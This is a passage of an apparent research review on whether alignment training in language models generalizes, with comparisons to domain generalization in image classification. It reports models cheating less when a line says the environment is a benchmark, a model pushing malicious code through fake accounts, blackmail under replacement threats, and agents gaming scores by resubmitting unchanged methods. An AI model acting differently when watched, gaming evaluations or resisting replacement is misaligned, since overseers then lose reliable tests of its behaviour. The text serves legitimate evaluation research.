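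Whether behaviour depends on the cue is a separate question. peralice (2026) tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by adding one line to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
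| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Only the line differed, so it must have caused most of the drop in Fable 5.2. On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had accidental flaws, and peralice has the impression that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A model that had learned to recognize traps would behave this way. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but in this task Fable 5.2 did not show the consistency that the constitution calls for.

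Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. cheema reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how, or how much, awareness changed those choices.

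A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark of evaluation awareness (2026), notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes experiments with mixed results. Changing test awareness inside models shifted safety behaviour in different directions depending on the model, while adding or removing written remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

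A model can have a low overall failure rate even when its behaviour depends strongly on the cue. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 0.5% of those. If its overall rate of misbehaviour is 1%, its rate in the remaining runs must be 13%, since 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 13% = 1%. If real use resembles the remaining runs, the overall rate is far too low. A developer can't reliably measure the two rates separately from written reasoning, because a model can suspect a test without writing this down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did so in about 29% of transcripts.

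More realistic tests would help, but they can only be so realistic. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its content to recognize it, so a model can recognize a test even if its format is perfectly realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test.

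Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Do flawed values correct themselves?

Some replies to Gao's post on magic OOD generalization argued that values generalize less well than skills. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later post from the company Goodfire AI, sets out the argument in full.

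Suppose a model has learned to calculate logarithms, but has also learned from a spurious correlation in its training data that the answer almost always starts with 2. Later it uses a wrong logarithm in a simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation gives a bad result. The model looks for the error, finds the logarithm and recalculates it without the heuristic. It corrects the mistake without a trainer because the mistake interfered with its own goal.

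Suppose raters sometimes rewarded flattery, so the model has learned to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. It may notice these desires, but they don't make any of its simulations fail. Whether it changes them depends on what else it currently values. It might give up flattery, but it might also give up being nice. A model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended would correct these desires, but the trainers would first have to make it want that.

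The post compares this with human evolution. Adrenaline helps people escape a tiger but can hurt them in a maths test, so they try to stay calm. Evolution also gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children. Contraception has weakened that link, and few people feel a need to bring their desires back in line with evolution's "goal".

A related argument is that even badly designed training teaches some skills, because skills lower the error on almost any task. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but uses Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still becomes more capable. However, a model trained for values with the wrong reward learns the wrong values. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, had already described as a central difficulty that capabilities tend to generalize better than alignment.

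In the bridge example, the simulation provides feedback from the target domain, which domain generalization lacks. The argument therefore depends more on feedback than on the difference between skills and values. The failures in DomainBed were all failures of skill, and an image classifier that mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel gets no feedback on the mistake. A language model's skill at conceptual research should also correct itself slowly, because mistakes there may stay hidden for years.

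Values can get some feedback too, but it has to come from people. A comment on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that developers learn from each generation of models and can add whatever was missing to the training data or the model spec. This assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, and the commenter warns that self-improving AI systems could break that pattern. Developers must also notice the flaws, which becomes harder if models recognize when they are being tested. The post itself reviews the wider dispute and traces part of it to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them.

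Gao's principle also drew the objection that refusing every out-of-distribution step would have ruled out language models in advance. This objection is weaker against the self-correction argument, because predicting text is a skill and the text itself contains the correct predictions.

The ethical advice experiment is better evidence against general pessimism about whether good values carry over. In that experiment, good conduct spread from chats to agent tasks, although nothing in those tasks corrected the model. The self-correction argument is a reason to expect small flaws in values to persist, but it doesn't show that good values fail to carry over.

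### Broadening the training set

If behaviour carries over poorly to distant situations, a developer can bring the training data closer to them. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes doing this in two ways, by including more kinds of decision and by varying the contexts in which they occur. Its three example scenarios are:

- A user argues convincingly that the model should copy its weights out of the developer's control to prevent a disaster.
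- A strong argument concludes that the model's real goal differs from the one in its system prompt.
- The model realizes that it could influence people so that the world runs in ways almost everyone would prefer.

The post compares this with teaching a network to recognize forks, which its author's laboratory once did. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognizing one with four, since four lies between the familiar cases. A fork with six tines is harder, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is harder still. The post likens training a chatbot and hoping that it would run the world well to the case of the wooden fork.

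The image results support the basic idea, since adding a source domain with reversed colours was enough for standard training to produce a classifier that relies on shape. The post is cautious about how much this approach would help with alignment, because little research has tested it directly. It also warns that the training could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it would never seek power, a model that reasons well may decide that this conclusion is mistaken.

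The main objection is that broadening the training data uses up the held-out tests. Suppose a developer has 20 kinds of high-stakes scenario, trains on 15 and tests on five. The model fails two of the tests, so the developer adds those scenarios to the training data and has three left. If this continues, the model will eventually pass everything, but the developer will have no unseen kind left to test whether it learned a principle or 20 special cases. Anthropic made its own tests less informative in the same way by training on near-copies of them.

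Permanently reserving some scenarios for testing would limit the damage, but it would leave important decisions out of training. Training on the ethical advice data may be a better compromise, since it improved behaviour on the tests even though the data didn't resemble them. But neither approach removes the test cue, because every scenario a developer invents is staged, even if its dilemmas, tools and users are new. A model that can tell when a scenario is staged may learn to behave well only in staged ones.

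### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from domain generalization | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source data cannot decide between rules that agree on all of it | Fully | This is a matter of logic. A written principle can favour one rule, but only by adding an assumption. |
| Selecting models by source scores can discard the best one | Fully | Developers also choose between models using the situations they can check. |
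| Undisclosed target information makes a method look better than it is | Fully | A developer who knows the expected failure can aim documents or rewards at it. |
| A good average can hide a harmful subgroup | Fully | The problem is worse here, because one severe action can outweigh millions of good ones. |
| Varied sources help more than extra examples of the same kind | In part | Developers can vary the content of a scenario, but not the fact that they staged it. |
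| Specialized training objectives rarely beat standard training | In part | Developers can also use documents and explanations, which the image comparisons did not include. |
| Apparent generalization may come from pretraining | In part | This applies to familiar topics, but no text records how a sufficiently capable model behaved when it could escape control. |
| Labelled target data show whether a method worked | In part | This holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. |
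| The developer cannot state the intended rule to the model | Not at all | A language model can read the rule, although it may not follow it. |
| Theory can give the number of source domains needed | Not at all | The proofs cover simple models with a known number of spurious features, and nobody can count those in conversations. |

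## What would a fair test of an alignment-steering method look like?

Many published gains in image classification shrank when DomainBed compared the methods on equal terms. Alignment researchers have attempted fewer shared tests, and an early one had some of the same problems.

### GENIES, an early benchmark

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studies reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers use these judgements to train other models. Nobody can score a reward model on tasks that people can't check, so the paper uses stand-in tasks with known answers. For example, it trains a reward model on easy maths problems and tests it on hard ones. The paper compares this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

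One test uses 69 pairs of source and target data in eight categories. In six categories, the target differs greatly from the source, for example in subject, difficulty or language. The other two probe for particular errors. In one of these pairs, the better response is always the shorter one in the source and always the longer one in the target. In another, the target offers rewards such as $100 for disobeying the instruction.

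A method could train only on source data. It could look at target examples only one at a time, which ruled out searching the target set for clusters. Its score on each pair was

(S − Z) / T,

where S is its accuracy on the target. Z is the accuracy of an untrained rule that picks whichever response the pretrained model finds more probable, and T is the accuracy of a model trained on target data. If S is 70%, Z is 50% and T is 90%, the score is 22%. Subtracting Z removes the credit for what pretraining already supplied.

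A version of LLaMA-30B trained to judge answers to Python programming problems also judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Despite this, the probes suggest that the model had not learned what it means to follow an instruction. Averaged over all the targets, the fine-tuned model's choices matched "follows the instruction" 66% of the time and the untrained rule, "probable text", 70% of the time.

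For the final benchmark, Clymer and colleagues kept 15 varied pairs on which standard fine-tuning had generalized badly. The best method, mass mean shift, takes the difference between a model's average internal activations for good and bad responses. It then scores a new response by how closely its activations point in the direction of that difference. The table shows some of the methods. A model that matched T on every pair would score 48% on the benchmark.

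| Method | The 15 benchmark pairs | All very different targets | All probes for specific errors | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12% | 7% | 14% | 86% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 4% | −20% | 16% | 53% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 4% | 7% | 9% | 94% |
| Prompt tuning | −1% | −6% | 9% | 84% |
| Random guessing | −1% | −24% | 8% | 50% |

Mass mean shift leads standard fine-tuning by eight points on the benchmark. On the full set, the two methods tie on the very different targets, and mass mean shift leads by five points on the probes. Part of the eight-point lead therefore comes from choosing pairs on which standard fine-tuning had failed. Even the best method was close to chance or below it on six of the benchmark's 15 pairs.

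The last column repeats a pattern from image classification. A developer who chose a method by in-distribution accuracy would have picked standard fine-tuning.

Small models may be good enough for early comparisons, which would make testing cheaper. Accuracy across the 69 pairs correlated at 0.90 between a 7-billion-parameter model and the 30-billion-parameter one, although nobody knows whether this holds for much larger gaps in size.

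### What has followed it

Later work has mostly addressed parts of the problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. It also separates two easily confused kinds of shift. One changes only the wording, by paraphrasing the responses or translating them into French or Spanish, while the other changes the subject from general chat to maths and code.

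Other researchers have compared or proposed ways of limiting what fine-tuning spreads. Azarbal and colleagues ran seven methods on the same two tasks. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, use no data from the target and leave the training data unchanged. They find directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts, and remove them throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length 1, this replaces the activations h with

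h − (h · v) v.

The model then can't use that concept to fit the training data. Someone still has to decide which concepts are unwanted.

A test also needs cases where the right verdict is known. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a way to build them. The researchers fine-tune a model on transcripts from several policies, each with an assigned behaviour for each kind of task. The fine-tuned model behaves approximately like a mixture of those policies, and reinforcement learning then favours whichever policy earns the most reward on the training tasks. Suppose one policy earns 0.90 in training and behaves well elsewhere, while another earns 0.95 and behaves badly elsewhere. Training should favour the second policy, so a good steering method should prevent the resulting bad behaviour, and a good test should detect it if it occurs. The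 researchers acknowledge that failures built this way may not resemble those that arise naturally.

The most complete test procedure so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The evaluation had four parts:

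1. The agents tried to improve the target model's scores on three to five public benchmarks, without seeing the test questions.
2. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or instruction following.
3. Among the leading methods, the researchers picked the one that did best on a further benchmark that the agents never knew about.
4. They tested that method with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke misconduct. They had not used Petri to choose anything.

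The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

### Seven rules

Each rule below guards against a mistake that occurred or could have occurred in domain generalization.

| Rule | Mistake it would catch | Case from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
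| Compare with a tuned baseline that has the same data and compute | A gain that comes from better tuning or extra training | RSC's published lead on PACS disappeared in DomainBed |
| State beforehand how the final model will be selected | A method that works only when someone selects models on the target | IRM scored 65.2% on reversed colours with oracle selection and 10.1% without |
| Hold out whole domains | Learning the format or topic of the test | Training on half of MuSR raised scores equally on the other half |
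| Disclose every use of target scores | Reporting the best of many attempts as if it were the only one | Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by target accuracy, and said so |
| Report the worst group | A good average that hides a serious failure | Better models did worse on a large subset of chest X-rays |
| Repeat the whole procedure | Luck in training or in the search for settings | DomainBed repeated its hyperparameter search three times |
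| Check what pretraining contained | Crediting a method with what the model already knew | CLIP lost over half its accuracy on drawings when trained without them |

Some of these rules need more care with language models, including the choice of baseline, which depends on the claim. Almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, so *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measures emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. If misaligned answers rise from 2% to 12% after training on insecure code and from 2% to 5% after training on secure code, the insecurity accounts for seven of the ten percentage points.

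Midtraining needs four conditions, because its advocates claim that documents change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. To test this, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* calculates

(documents and fine-tuning) − (fine-tuning only) − (documents only) + (neither).

Suppose a model favours American things 40% of the time at baseline, 45% after cheese chats alone, 60% after documents alone and 75% after both. Adding the documents to the cheese chats raises the rate by 30 points, from 45% to 75%. But the documents alone raise it by 20 points, from 40% to 60%, so only 10 points come from the combination.

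When *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the cheese experiment on six models, this quantity was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, borderline in one and not significant in five. On Llama, it was 16 points for the American value and −4 (not significantly different from zero) for affordability. The replication used one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the data, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four runs. The documents often influence preferences, but the evidence that they change what the model learns from the chats is less consistent than the original result suggested.

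The human baseline in the automated study was also an unequal comparison. It came from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one. But the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

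Deciding what to hold out is also harder. An image benchmark usually comes with obvious domains, such as hospitals, but conversations vary in topic, format and kind of temptation, so a test can be new in one respect and familiar in the others. In the shipping experiments, the researchers reserved ten of 100 prompt templates and some crew and port names for testing. This guards against memorized wording, but the task is still the same as in training.

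The argument for reporting worst-group performance is strong when the model under test is a reward model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model may learn to exploit the weaknesses of the reward model it is trained against, so one bad area can matter more than a good average. The automated study addressed a similar concern by scoring methods on the geometric mean of their improvements. If a method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero.

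Researchers can limit what a model already knows about a test from pretraining in at least two ways. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before anyone had published the blackmail scenario. The shipping experiments took place in an invented world, with the crews' prices set so that a control model chose by price about as often as by charter. Without that adjustment, a preference from pretraining could have looked like an effect of the documents.

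These rules assume that the test measures the intended behaviour, which is easy to get wrong. In an early version of the shipping task, the charter did not always single out one crew, and models then took the cheapest of those left. This mixed the two motives the researchers wanted to separate. In the invented programming language, models got better at problems whose reference solutions used undemonstrated rules. This looked like generalization until the researchers read the code and found workarounds that avoided those rules.

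### The best of 20 datasets

Developers of alignment training often create many versions of a dataset and keep the one that does best on a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of test scenarios, and a developer makes 20 datasets that each lower the true average rate to 20%. All 20 are equally good, and the real gain from any of them is two percentage points.

The measured rates will still differ. If each test has 200 scenarios, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 points. Suppose training the same model twice on the same dataset also changes its true rate, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Together these give a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or 7.7 points below it here.

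| Measurement | Expected misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Model without the added training | 22% |
| Average over all 20 datasets | 20% |
| Winning model, on the test that selected it | 12.3% |
| Winning model, on new scenarios of the same kind | 15.9% |
| New model trained on the winning dataset, on new scenarios | 20% |

The developer would report a gain of 9.7 points, almost five times the real one. Testing the winning model on new scenarios would remove the effect of luck in the original test but not in the training run, because that particular model really is somewhat better than average. The developer would have to retrain on the same dataset to find that it is no better than the other 19. Using 2,000 scenarios instead of 200 would help little, moving the winner's score from 12.3% to 14.2%.

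In the automated study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, though the method already worked well.

This kind of luck can't explain the largest gains in the alignment studies. With the noise assumed above, even the best of 1,000 equally good datasets would beat the average by only about 13 points, but the ethical advice data lowered misbehaviour by about 21. Selection could more easily have affected small differences between versions of a dataset.

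A dataset can also score best because it suits only this kind of test. Testing on new scenarios of the same kind would not reveal this, and neither would retraining. The near-copies of the blackmail test are an example.

### How much the alignment studies knew about their tests

The table shows, for each of the main experiments, whether the researchers prepared the material with the tested failure in mind, whether they compared versions by their test scores, and whether there was another test that had not guided the work.

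| Experiment | Prepared for the tested failure? | Versions compared on the test? | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: spec about self-preservation | Yes. The spec discusses fear of shutdown, and the test threatens the model with replacement | Yes, three kinds of spec | Another team's retraining confirmed the result on the same test |
| Kutasov and colleagues: near-copies of the tests | Yes, closely | Yes, several instructions for generating responses | A broader audit showed no improvement |
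| Kutasov and colleagues: ethical advice | In part. Users are tempted to break rules or avoid oversight, but the AI is not | Yes | The broader audit showed the best result of the models compared |
| Kutasov and colleagues: constitution and stories | Not for blackmail specifically | Yes, different mixtures and amounts | Questions about values and a lighter audit both improved |
| Tan and colleagues: inoculation | Yes. The instruction names or describes the trait | Yes, several instructions | One instruction worked on three datasets |
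| OpenAI: documents about AI choices | No, the team reused another group's documents | One set of good behaviour and one of bad | Chat and agent tests showed no consistent effect |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*: shipping charter | Yes. The documents describe the decisions in the test | Yes, as the purpose of the study | An invented programming language gave similar results |
| Chen and colleagues: automated search | Yes. The agents' briefing defines the failure and names the benchmarks | Yes, about 150 attempts | A separate audit mostly confirmed the gains |

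Comparing versions of a method on a test is normal and often the purpose of the experiment. It is a problem only when someone treats the highest-scoring version's result as an unbiased estimate of how well the method works.

The ethical advice experiment is the most convincing of the large positive results. Its researchers used the blackmail and sabotage tests heavily, and they say that trying many dataset variants was one of the most important parts of their work. But the advice data look quite different from those tests, and the improvement extended to the broader audit. The researchers also repeated some comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 conversations and got similar results, so dataset size is an unlikely explanation.

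Li and colleagues' result on the same family of tests has replicated well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that the released Qwen2.5-32B model misbehaved 3.3% of the time, close to the published 5%, and that a retrained version misbehaved 6% of the time. On Qwen3-32B, however, the advantage over fine-tuning without documents shrank from seven points to about three.

The same team also tested how well the result survives bad fine-tuning data by replacing some of the good answers with answers that went against the spec. With 2% bad answers, the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 31% of the time, compared with 65% for the model without midtraining. With 20% bad answers, the midtrained model was back at 67%, the rate before any alignment training. Li and colleagues had reported a much flatter curve, but it started from about 50% misbehaviour with no bad answers at all. That starting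 rate doesn't match their main result, their released model or the retrained one. The documents therefore did protect the model, but less than the original curve suggested.

OpenAI's experiment used the least information about its distant tests and found the smallest effect. That fits the results in image classification, where most of the large gains depended on information about the target domain. But this is only one experiment, and it also differed from the others in its documents and later training.

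A further test stays useful only until someone optimizes for it. In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time to improve its Petri score. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%, with only about 2,400 training examples. But because the search used Petri scores, the 65% is biased upward in the same way as the score of the winner among the 20 datasets. Comparing the two models on a different audit would be more informative.

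The team would also report how many versions it tried, including the unsuccessful ones, and how often it looked at each test, so that readers could estimate the resulting bias.

### Is it a flaw to know which failure to expect?

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what kind of misconduct they wanted to prevent. Whether that weakens their results is disputed.

One argument against tailoring training data to a known failure is that developers want steering to make a model behave well in situations nobody anticipated. Suppose one team writes documents about why fear of shutdown distorts judgement, another writes general stories about decent AI systems, and both reduce blackmail to 1%. Only the second result gives much evidence about failures that neither team thought of. Chen and colleagues recognize this limit in their own method. Their agents have nothing to optimize when a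 failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. GENIES restricted the generation of extra training data for a similar reason, because extra examples could turn a hard shift into an easier one.

However, every method needs some assumption to generalize, and knowledge of the likely failure is one of the better sources of assumptions. Designers of a tumour detector can reasonably use what pathologists know about tissue stains, and developers of language models can likewise use what they know about flattery, blackmail and cheating on tests. Casademunt and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it needs only a set of unwanted concepts, since better training data are not always practical to obtain.

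Kutasov and colleagues take a position between the two. They think training directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, is sensible. But they consider blackmail a sign of a much broader failure, so training on copies of the blackmail test would probably stop the blackmail without fixing the underlying failure.

It seems legitimate to us for researchers to know the type of failure in advance if developers will also know it before they release a model, and if the claim covers only that type of failure. "This training reduces blackmail in settings we did not train on" is a useful result, but it doesn't support "this training makes the model behave well in settings we did not foresee". The broader claim needs a test that the researchers could not have prepared for.

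One way to get such a test is to fix the documents, training data and selection rule on a certain date, then test the model only on kinds of failure that other people discover later. New material keeps appearing. For example, Anthropic has run newer simulations on models from six companies, in which a model might protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. Researchers who developed a method only against blackmail could test it on these scenarios without further changes. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest training a system to predict the failures of one generation of models from what people knew about the previous generation.

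Another way is to separate the people or models who write the training material from those who know the test. In the shipping experiments, an AI model planned the documents from a 52-word description of the setting. It had not seen either policy, so it could not put hints about the goal into titles or topics. Several models, including the planner, then received the policy they were to describe and wrote the text. An alignment team could go further and keep everyone who writes the documents from learning which failures the test covers.

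Testing on later failures delays the answer, possibly until after the model's release. Writing the training material without knowledge of the failure gives up information that might have made the training more effective. A developer could run one version with full knowledge of the failure and one without, then report the difference in results as a measure of how much that knowledge helped.
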